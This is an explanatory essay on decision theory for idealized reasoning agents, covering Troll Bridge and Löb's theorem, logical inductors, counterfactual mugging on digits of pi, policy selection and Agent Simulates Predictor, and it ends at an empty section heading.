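Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, U() = −10". Demski's version of the proof applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter pointed out that such a step isn't valid in general. Making the assumptions in the opposite order, and filling in a step that other commenters had to work out, gives this argument:

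1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the agent would have stayed unless PA had proved that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
4. PA has thus proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA therefore also proves "if the agent crosses, U() = 10", because the "if" part is provably false.
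6. This is the first statement the agent looks for, and it crosses if PA proves it. PA can verify all this, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
7. Lines 4 and 6 make PA inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U() = −10.
8. Lines 2 to 7 establish C, so if PA proves C, then C is true.
9. PA can prove line 8, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

If PA is consistent, it proves no better payoff for crossing, and the agent stays.

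Demski doesn't object to the agent's choice. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe, because that would require proving that PA is consistent. But he finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### The parallel with the smoking lesion

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion problem. In each, the agent may have an internal defect (a lesion, or inconsistent logic) that would cause both a certain action and a bad outcome. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and the proof-based agent doesn't cross, because crossing would imply that its logic is inconsistent. Both agents evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and working out what follows, as if they had observed themselves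 taking it. Demski now considers Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", because he is dissatisfied with the original's setup.

The parallel with the smoking lesion problem isn't exact. Some smokers have the lesion, so the correlation exists whatever the agent concludes. In Troll Bridge, if PA is consistent, the statement that crossing leads to an explosion is true only because the agent doesn't cross, and the agent doesn't cross because it has proved that statement.

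### An agent that can take risks

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, so it might be expected to cross. *Troll Bridge* shows that it may refuse as well. The agent in this version gives probability 1 to everything it can prove and probability 0 to everything it can refute. It follows these rules, in order:

1. If crossing has probability zero, cross.
2. If staying has probability zero, stay.
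3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, and stay if they are equal.

The first two rules form a probabilistic chicken rule, which keeps the conditional expectations defined. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross.

Suppose that the agent's logic proves C, and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain that crossing yields −10, so crossing cannot have had a higher expected utility than staying. It must have crossed because of the first rule, so the bridge explodes and C is true. Thus if C is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem C is provable. The agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays.

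The size of the loss hardly matters to this argument. If the explosion costs only 0.000001, the agent becomes certain that crossing will cost it 0.000001 and still stays. Suppose it instead gave the explosion some probability p if it crossed. Crossing would then be worth

10(1 − p) − 0.000001p

which is positive unless p is above about 0.9999999. An agent with any reasonable confidence in its own logic should take that risk. The proof-based agent at least had the excuse that it couldn't weigh risks, whereas this agent can weigh them and gives up 10 to avoid a negligible loss.

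The proof depends on the details of the agent's code. One commenter noticed that changing the first agent's default action would make the argument fail, and the same concern applies to how this agent breaks ties. Demski replies that the troll can be changed to match. If the agent crosses when the two options tie, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever they tie, and the proof works as before. He adds that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

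Several readers thought that an agent uncertain about mathematics would avoid the problem, since it might cross before it found the proof. Demski answered that even an uncertain agent becomes certain of C once it has seen the proof. One reader then objected that Löb's theorem is about what PA can prove, while a limited agent can find only finitely many proofs. Demski referred him to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), in which Critch proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited resources. For a limited agent, the argument needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may not find the right proof.

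### A learner that stops crossing

Learning programs often explore at random, occasionally taking an action that doesn't look best. The agent could apparently settle the matter this way, by crossing a few times and seeing what happens. Exploration closely resembles the chicken rule. An agent might take an action when it has proved that it won't, when the action has probability zero, when its probability is below some small ε, or at random with probability ε. The first three rules apply to actions the agent is confident it won't take, and the last ensures that it sometimes takes every action anyway.

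Demski therefore has the troll treat exploration as another dumb reason to cross. The agent meets a bridge in every round. It usually takes the action with the higher expected utility, but occasionally it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. The bridge explodes if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent.

Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing in a given round yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Its logic could also prove that staying yields 0, so crossing didn't look better. The agent must have crossed because it was exploring or because it was following the chicken rule, and the latter would mean that PA is inconsistent. The bridge explodes in both cases, so crossing yields −10. Löb's theorem then gives an unconditional proof that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays whenever it isn't exploring.

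Demski reports that the same thing happens to an agent that gets its probabilities from a logical inductor. Such an agent may cross for a long time, collecting 10 whenever it crosses deliberately, and seem to have learned that the bridge is safe, but it stops crossing when it finds the Löbian proof. He leaves out the proof, which is more complicated, so readers can't check this result as they can the others.

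A learner that doesn't reason about logic behaves differently depending on its initial expectations, while the agents that reason logically stop crossing whatever they believed at first. If the learner starts out expecting the bridge to explode, it will cross only when exploring, and each explosion will confirm that expectation. If it starts out expecting a high enough payoff from crossing, it will cross deliberately, get 10, and continue to cross.

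A harsher troll could punish every crossing that isn't justified by a record of safe crossings. No learner could then build up such a record, so none would ever cross. Demski finds this version uninteresting because the learner hasn't made a mistake. In the original problem, we have a strong sense that the agent could cross and be fine.

### Why the chicken rule doesn't help

In Troll Bridge, an agent that has proved that crossing is bad would cross only because of the rule that blocks spurious counterfactuals, and the troll punishes agents that cross because of that rule.

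The connection is easier to see in terms of models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, it has strange models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. The chicken rule guarantees that for each action there is a model in which the agent takes it, so supposing the action doesn't lead to explosion. But if the agent actually stays, the models in which it crosses are all strange ones. So when the agent works out what would happen if it crossed, it considers only models in which its own logic is inconsistent. In most problems this does no harm, because the payoff doesn't depend on whether PA is consistent.

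Simply dropping the rule would bring back the spurious counterfactuals, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. For some simple agents, Benson-Tilsen's theorem also counts against dropping it. Replacing it would require another way of excluding spurious proofs. Garrabrant's conjecture might have provided one, but it fails on the same example. Demski also mentions the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and we have to accept that agents will be vulnerable to it.

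### Is it reasonable to refuse?

The first commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought that the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will explode. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory go further and say that the agent's action controls whether PA is consistent, and that the problem is therefore unfair. Demski regards this as the central point of the dispute.

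His reply uses a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reflects that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. She concludes that she would bungle it if she made the move, so she doesn't make it. Her mistake is to judge the move by what it would reveal about her before judging it by its consequences.

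The commenter objected that a player whose skill varies from day to day would be right to take her recent blunders into account. Demski conceded this. If she has independent reason to think a move is a sign of a bad day, she can reasonably expect to play badly after it. But her reasoning is circular if she calls a move foolish only because she would play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because the move is foolish.

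The proof-based agent may have an independent reason of this kind. It never takes risks and can't know that the bridge is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski grants that its refusal may therefore be sane. The probabilistic agent can cross as a calculated risk, so crossing would not by itself indicate a fault, and its certainty rests only on the circular argument. The defence therefore covers the proof-based agent, which loses least by refusing, but not the probabilistic agent, which gives up 10 to avoid losing 0.000001.

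Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its action would bring about. Demski agreed. The difficulty, as Eisenstat had noted, is that nobody has a logical equivalent of cutting the arrows that lead into an action in a causal graph.

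A third suggestion was that the agent should stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski pointed out that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other estimates are still unreliable. A theory that told the agent when to stop would first have to solve another hard problem.

### Counterfactuals that ignore some proofs

Every version of the argument relies on the assumption that if the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it will expect −10 from crossing. Eisenstat suggested dropping this assumption. In his view, counterfactual beliefs are subjective, like probabilities, and a theory should impose only a few constraints on them. One constraint is that if an agent believes s would follow from action a, and then takes a, s must be true. On this view, the agent need not give up its belief about an action just because it has a proof about that action.

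In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that this is too permissive, because it would allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem forever. He also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that guarantee a loss. He concludes that the two should agree, as EDT requires, and reports that Eisenstat came to accept this argument.

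His solution is to make the two kinds of expectation agree in every situation that actually arises, without calculating one from the other. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying on both measures. The Löbian argument begins by supposing that the agent has proved C. Its conditional expectation for crossing would then fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. In that case the agent would cross because crossing looked best, which is not a dumb reason, and the bridge would hold. So the argument can't derive "C is true" from "C is provable", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent never finds a proof of C, so its conditional expectation remains 10, equal to its counterfactual expectation.

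A troll could still punish anyone who acts on a counterfactual expectation that differs from the conditional one. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who departs from EDT, and EDT agents don't cross either. The agent would therefore have no safe way to cross and no reason to regret staying put.

The account drops the principle that an agent's expectations about its actions must follow from what it can prove. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* found this alarming, since an agent could prove that crossing would destroy it and might still cross. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice" he was making, and argued that any solution requires a similar one. He thinks agents should learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them, so that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges can trust that record. He notes that if the method works, the agent never really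 encounters the proof it would have to ignore.

Demski has not shown how to build such an agent. He wrote in 2021 that he had lower confidence in the proposal because he hadn't worked out a detailed theory, and readers have since asked whether anyone has done the mathematics. The rules would have to make counterfactual expectations converge on conditional ones while still letting them differ inside the Löbian argument.

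Newcomb's problem shows why experience alone may not be enough. In Demski's version, the agent faces a perfect predictor round after round, with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the large one. Let q be the agent's probability of taking one box. It considers two hypotheses about what each choice would pay:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The choice does not affect the prediction | 10q | 1 + 10q |
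| The prediction changes with the choice | 10 | 1 |

If the agent takes one box, q becomes 1 and both hypotheses correctly give $10 for that choice. If it takes both boxes, q becomes 0 and both hypotheses correctly give $1. The hypotheses disagree only about the option the agent didn't take, whose payoff it never observes. An agent that starts out believing the first hypothesis can take one box, receive $10, and conclude that it would have received $11 by taking both.

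One possible remedy uses bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action, so that a hypothesis is never rewarded for its claims about untaken options. But in the standard theory, the price of such a bet depends on proofs about the action, so the Troll Bridge argument would apply again. Preventing this would mean abandoning the usual definition of conditional probability, the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. Even a finished version would not be updateless, so it would not solve counterfactual mugging.

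## Deciding under uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that acts only on theorems has no basis for choosing when its search ends without one, as in the bet on the trillionth digit of pi. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will. The program either finds a proof within its search limit or doesn't. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may instead need some degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available.

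Ordinary probability theory can't tell an agent how confident to be about mathematics it hasn't worked out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and we haven't done the calculation. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for learning about the coin, which we can do only by observation, but not for learning about the digit, which we can do by thinking alone.

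Suppose this digit is in fact a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. We could suspend that law until someone proves the implication, but this leaves open what probability to assign to the digit being a 7 in the meantime.

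### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 1/2. The prices change from day to day while a slow deductive process supplies theorems. By day n, for example, it might have supplied every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

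A trader is a rule that determines which shares to buy and sell, given the day and the price history. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process supplies the theorem, every share is worth $1. The trader's profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit, although the trader risked only the finite sum spent before the theorem was supplied.

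In the general definition, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems supplied so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

A trader can profit even from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves that at least one of two sentences is true, without proving either. A trader who buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

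Self-reference creates a difficulty because a sentence can be about its own price. For example, "my price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false otherwise, so they should sell it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this difficulty by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

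The main theorem of "Logical Induction" is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Roughly, the construction combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain.

The inductor can then recognize patterns long before it can check them. If an efficient program lists an endless series of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If no efficient method predicts distant digits of pi, then before the inductor has time to compute such a digit, the probability it assigns to a 7 approaches 10%, and the probability it assigns to an even digit approaches 50%. Otherwise, a trader could profit on average by repeatedly buying underpriced shares or selling overpriced ones.

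These guarantees are about the long run. They allow any finite number of bad prices and give no useful bound on how long they last. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and point out that it doesn't make decisions, not even about what to think about next.

### Conditioning on one's own action

The simplest way to decide with a logical inductor is to follow EDT. At stage n, the agent uses the day's prices to calculate

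E_n(U | A = a)

for each action a, and takes the action with the highest value. This requires no graph and no proofs about payoffs, only that each action has a probability above zero.

As in the repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the agent never observes the payoff of an action it doesn't take. If it faces the choice between $5 and $10 repeatedly, then with some logical inductors it ends up always taking the $5. In one such inductor's market, a single trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $10 option would pay nothing. The bet is conditional on the agent taking the $10. The agent follows the market's prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet in the next round.

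This is compatible with the inductor's guarantee, because nobody can make money by correcting the price of the $10 option while the agent never takes it. If the inductor's prices were fully consistent with everything it had already proved, this simple version of the problem would disappear, because PA easily proves what each option pays. The problem would remain wherever the agent had to learn payoffs from experience.

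One remedy is to explore by taking any action whose probability falls below some small ε. The agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. But in many real decisions, taking a bad action even that often could be disastrous. An action taken to explore may also have different results from the same action taken deliberately, as happens at Troll Bridge.

Suppose that besides the $5 or $10, the agent receives a bonus of $100 times the probability its inductor assigned to it taking the $5. An agent that predictably takes the $5 gets about $105 a round, and one that predictably takes the $10 gets about $10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the bonus, and in those rounds taking the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent therefore settles on the $10 and gets about $95 less a round than it could. For the same reason,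 an agent will learn to defect against an opponent of similar power that is trying to imitate it, because it gets a better result whenever it tries defecting.

### A coin made of mathematics

An agent with accurate estimates for untaken actions would still face the problem of counterfactual mugging. Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009). Omega finds that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and asks for the $100. Omega would have paid the $10,000 if the digit were odd, on the same terms as before.

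Let p be the agent's probability that the digit is odd. If Omega predicts correctly, refusing is worth nothing and a policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p)

If the agent assigns probability p = 1/2 to the digit being odd, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Paying remains the better policy until p falls below 1/101, when the agent is about 99% sure that the digit is even. Once the agent has computed that the digit is even, p is zero and paying loses $100. Better logical counterfactuals don't change this, because paying Omega wouldn't make the digit odd.

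When a digit is odd, Omega must work out what the agent would do if it were even. Nesov's example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program pays only if the digit is odd. If Omega ran the program unchanged, the program would compute the digit, find it odd and pay. Omega therefore replaces the program's test "is this digit odd?" with the answer "no". The altered program refuses to pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

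A program might not contain the test as a separate part that Omega can replace. Nesov answers that the meaning of the question identifies the part of the agent's reasoning that answers it. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the number 0 replaced the digit, so that it had to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. He later concluded that there is no objective answer even for the digit of pi, and that the result depends on how Omega's program works. He contrasted this with an Omega that asks what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, which has a definite answer, like the driver's question about the hitchhiker.

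The same discussion describes how an agent could pay without imagining false arithmetic. An agent that finds the digit even could suspect that it is the version Omega has altered, in which case its calculation is no evidence about pi. It would then act as though it didn't know the digit.

The problem can also be posed without a logical counterfactual. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about a certain digit today, but everyone will be able to compute it tomorrow. Today, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 tomorrow if the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the $1. An agent that Omega confidently expects to pay averages 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, while one that it expects to refuse averages $0. Omega never has to suppose anything false, because it makes its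 estimate before anyone knows the digit.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a similar problem devised by Dai. You have to write a decision algorithm now, while you think the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even. The algorithm will later be able to calculate the digit. You would probably want it to pay even when faced with a proof that the digit had the unfavorable parity.

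### Which state of ignorance?

An agent that wants to act as it would have chosen to before it knew the digit must decide which earlier state of knowledge to use. In the Bayesian version of UDT, the agent can use its prior. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its first prices reflect almost no mathematics and its prices on each later day reflect a little more.

An agent that decides too late already knows the digit and refuses. Deciding too early is also a problem, because the agent's probabilities may be nearly arbitrary, and so may the policy it picks. If it decided early enough, it would be unsure of simple sums and might make sacrifices for the sake of worlds in which they came out differently.

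Intuition supports some limit. If Omega offered the deal on the third digit of pi, which is 4, most people would keep their money. But someone who knows six digits would want to commit now to paying on more distant digits, even if she later memorizes them. Without that commitment, learning more mathematics would make her worse off in these problems.

The right stage also depends on which facts Omega's reasoning holds fixed. Suppose an agent gains $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that it would have paid $1 if the bit were 0. Another bit, which the agent may look at first, matches the hidden one 75% of the time. A policy of always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If Omega leaves the visible bit unchanged when it imagines the hidden one coming out differently, the agent can do better by paying only when the visible bit is 1:

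0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

The agent should therefore learn the visible bit, but not the hidden one, before it chooses a policy. This is the same lesson as in the variant with demonstration tosses, but it is harder to apply to mathematics because mathematical facts are closely connected. Many different calculations reveal the same digit of pi, so an agent may learn it from facts that Omega has left unchanged.

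An early stage must also be able to answer questions that didn't come up at the time. One idea is to give it extra time for each question, in proportion to the question's length. Writing "one trillion" takes only 13 digits, so the extra time would be far too short to compute the trillionth digit of pi, and the agent would pay. The extra time would be long enough to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent would refuse a deal that depended on that. A standard logical inductor can't easily work this way. Its traders may consult any price when they trade in any sentence, so one price can't be calculated separately from the rest.

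### Letting an early stage choose the policy

*Predictable Exploration* describes a two-stage procedure as "a hackish version of logical updatelessness". The agent runs an inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the prices of an inductor that has run much longer.

Demski develops this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017). For the decision at stage n, the agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage f(n). If f(n) were the base-2 logarithm of n, for example, the agent would choose its policy for roughly the millionth decision at stage 20. Each policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on picking it, and sometimes explores by choosing other policies at random.

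In the mugging with a digit of pi, the procedure converges to paying as long as the digit is too hard to compute at stage f(n). The agent follows this policy and pays even if the stage-n inductor has determined the digit. The procedure also learns to refuse to pay in the termite letter case, and to take $10 over $5 because exploration shows what each policy earns.

Demski's arguments concern what happens in the limit, and some of them are only sketches. He assumes an inductor that even traders with exponential computing time cannot exploit, so that its early stages have good beliefs about problems involving large numbers. The set of available policies must also grow slowly enough for the inductor to estimate their values properly.

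The choice of f has no principled basis. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays on easier digits but takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski acknowledges this trade-off and calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on where to stop. A commenter asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage f(n). *Predictable Exploration* considers such a hierarchy, but the hierarchy would still need an earliest stage that the agent trusts.

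Another of Demski's examples shows that an agent can select its policy at too late a stage even when digits of pi aren't involved. A creator builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only if it will predictably do so. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never have existed. If it doesn't yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists, policy selection leads it to plant the flowers. If it already knows from its axioms or sense data that it exists, it has no reason to plant them.

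Policy selection probably doesn't solve Troll Bridge, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the argument against crossing even at that early stage. It also doesn't give the agent a good way to keep reconsidering its policy as it thinks longer. Once the agent has chosen a policy at stage f(n), it is committed to that policy unless the policy itself includes a way of finding a better one.

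Demski concludes more broadly that logical counterfactuals depend on how far the agent has reasoned. At an early stage, the agent can condition on its policy, as EDT would, because it doesn't yet know enough to rule out the alternatives. Different stages give different answers about what would follow from a policy, and none is uniquely correct, though some are closer to the answers we want. On this view, the function M in Dai's original UDT would depend on how much thinking the agent had done.

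### Averaging over a series of problems

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (May 2017) takes the opposite course and assumes that the problem of logical counterfactuals is already solved. The agent has a trusted theory that computes what its utility would have been under another strategy. The paper considers whether such an agent could be logically updateless.

The agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems and chooses from a finite set of strategies. In each round, it compares the average utility each strategy would have earned over the previous rounds. It switches if another strategy would have done better than its current one by more than a fixed margin ε. The margin prevents it from switching forever between strategies that are almost equally good.

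Suppose each round is a counterfactual mugging decided by whether the next digit of pi is odd or even. If half the digits are odd, always paying earns an average of $4,950 per round, while always refusing earns nothing. The agent pays, even though it can compute every digit, because it compares average earnings over many rounds.

The accompanying theorem makes two assumptions about the sequence:

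- The average utility of each strategy settles down to a limit.
- Early mistakes wash out, so that an agent that eventually follows a strategy forever gets the same long-run average as one that followed it from the start.

Under these conditions, the agent's average also has a limit, which is at most ε below that of the best strategy. Once the averages have nearly settled, no other strategy can overtake the current one by more than ε, so the agent stops switching. By the second assumption, it then earns the long-run average of the strategy it has kept. The result still holds if the averages are too hard to compute and the agent uses a logical inductor's estimates instead.

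Even the example with pi relies on half of pi's digits being odd. Mathematicians expect this, but nobody has proved that the proportion of odd digits has a limit.

A bigger weakness is that the answer depends on the choice of sequence. If the sequence contains only the positions where the digit is even, paying loses $100 every time and the agent refuses, even though the mugging it faces could be identical in both sequences. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* compares the sequence to UDT's prior, because both determine the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. It suggests preferring the broader sequence but offers no universal one. The procedure also ignores the lasting effects of early choices, so it can fail badly if a single early decision has permanent effects.

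The post compares this method with asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal. Both choose from a finite set of strategies, take the method for evaluating counterfactuals as given and aim only at good results in the limit. Asymptotic decision theory explores at random and picks the strategy with the highest expected utility in the current round. In the mugging, an agent using it relies on the inductor's best current estimate, treats the digit as settled and refuses to pay.

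| Procedure | How it chooses | What it needs | Mugging with a digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy selection | Highest expected utility at an early stage | A suitable early stage | Pays if the early stage can't compute the digit |
| Average reward | Best average over earlier rounds | Logical counterfactuals and a suitable sequence | Pays if enough digits in the sequence are odd |
| Asymptotic decision theory | Highest expected utility now | A method for evaluating counterfactuals | Refuses |

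One commenter described the averaging as a way of adding artificial logical uncertainty. The post's author replied that the agent acts more as though it didn't know which problem in the sequence it was facing, and that it doesn't forget any particular fact, whereas returning to an earlier stage of the inductor would make it do so. In 2009, Nesov had similarly proposed treating the digit's position as the random element instead of the coin.

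### The happy dance problem

Conditioning on a policy is difficult even when the agent is certain about all the mathematics. In the happy dance problem, an agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can keep still or do an embarrassing dance, which it dislikes as much as losing $100. The agent should keep still because dancing has no effect on whether the money arrives, but it starts out expecting to dance.

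It seems natural to represent the policy of dancing as the statement "if the money arrives, I dance" and condition on that. With a 50% chance of the money and an 80% chance of dancing if it comes, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Value | Prior | Given "if money, dance" | Given "if money, no dance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money | $0 | 0.5 | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| Money, dance | $900 | 0.4 | 4/9 | 0 |
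| Money, no dance | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Expected value | | | $400 | $166.67 |

The agent compares two material conditionals, "if the money arrives, I dance" and "if the money arrives, I don't dance." Both are true whenever no money arrives, so conditioning on either one can remove only outcomes with money. Since the agent expects to dance, conditioning on the second removes most of those outcomes and makes the money much less likely. The agent therefore concludes that it should dance.

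One repair keeps the probability of the money at 50% and changes only the probability of dancing if the money arrives. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500, which is the right comparison. But in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the same repair keeps the probability of a full box fixed whatever the agent would do on seeing one, so it recommends taking both boxes.

A better representation of the policy is a claim about the agent's program, such as "given the input 'money', the program returns 'dance'". This can be true or false even if the money never arrives. In the happy dance problem, the program's response is independent of the money, so conditioning on it also gives $450 and $500. In the transparent-box problem, the predictor checks how the program responds to a full box, so the response and the box's contents are correlated. With this representation, the agent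 can dance in neither case and still leave the extra $1,000 behind when the predictor checks whether it would.

Dai's first UDT already represented decisions this way, but the agent still needs to know how strongly each output correlates with the rest of the world. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* takes those correlations from the inductor's early beliefs and uses the later market prices as the input.

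### Dai's list of unsolved problems

In September 2023, Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had perhaps made a mistake in presenting FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more academic philosophers by showing how many new problems this line of thought had uncovered.

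Two of the problems on Dai's list concern what an agent values. UDT's utility function covers the histories of whole world programs, so it cannot represent indexical values, which depend on the agent's own position. Humans seem to have such values. A person about to be copied might care equally about both future copies, while each copy would afterwards favour itself. The original person would have wanted to prevent this change. UDT also treats different views about how to reason from one's own existence as different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where such preferences would come from.

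Agents that interact can also face a commitment race, in which each wants to commit first so that the others have to adapt to it. Dai observes that such races extend to the order in which agents work out mathematical facts, and that the most obvious form of logical updatelessness is hard to put into practice. He finds game theory generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

Dai also describes a large population of UDT agents that contains a few CDT agents nobody can identify. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Suppose the UDT agents cooperate, 10% of the population follows CDT, and the payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the CDT agents average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. He asks what follows from the CDT agents' success.

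The last two difficulties concern M. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes its correlations with other agents a well-defined mathematical question. Humans don't have their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about such correlations. Dai also asks how to define logical conditionals and counterfactuals, and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any problem on the list, and most were wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

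## When the agent can work out the prediction

Agent Simulates Predictor is a variant of Newcomb's problem, usually credited to Gary Drescher, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program, but it reasons correctly about the agent in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program and see the answer before it chooses. Suppose it does so:

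1. The agent learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever the simulation showed.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing how the simulation comes out, so it expects the agent to take both and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent gets $1,000.

An agent that took one box without consulting the simulation would get $1,000,000, because the predictor could follow that reasoning too. The extra computing power costs the first agent $999,000, although it never believes anything false.

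### Who can prove what about whom

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns this into a theorem about proof-based agents. It uses two sets of axioms: PA, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and prove that PA is sound. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. It leaves the box empty if it finds a proof that the agent takes both, or no proof of either. The agent searches for proofs of the best payoff first, like the one Soares and Fallenstein describe. The result depends on which of them has the stronger axioms and which has the longer search:

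| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | Takes both, gets $1,000 |

Both results depend on a lemma. If a program provably stops within N steps, then ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 exactly when PA proves that it returns 1. PA can prove what the program returns by tracing the run, and ZFC proves that what PA proves about the program's output is true.

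In the first row, the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box under the same condition, so the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove that the agent takes one box. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

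In the second row, the lemma applies to the predictor. If the predictor fills the box, PA can trace the predictor's search and prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and proves no higher payoff, so the agent again takes both. ZFC has short proofs of these facts, so the predictor can prove that the agent takes both. It therefore leaves the box empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* sets up the same two cases with oracles instead of bounded searches, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend on the length limit.

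In the earlier world program for Newcomb's problem, the predictor called A(), so substituting a different output also changed the prediction. Here the predictor searches for proofs about A() without calling A(). Substituting 1 for A() doesn't change the search result, so PA gives the causal theorist's answer that taking one box would have paid nothing.

A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* noted that the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If PA had proved both or neither, it would at least not have given a definite wrong answer.

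### Having the proof and acting on it

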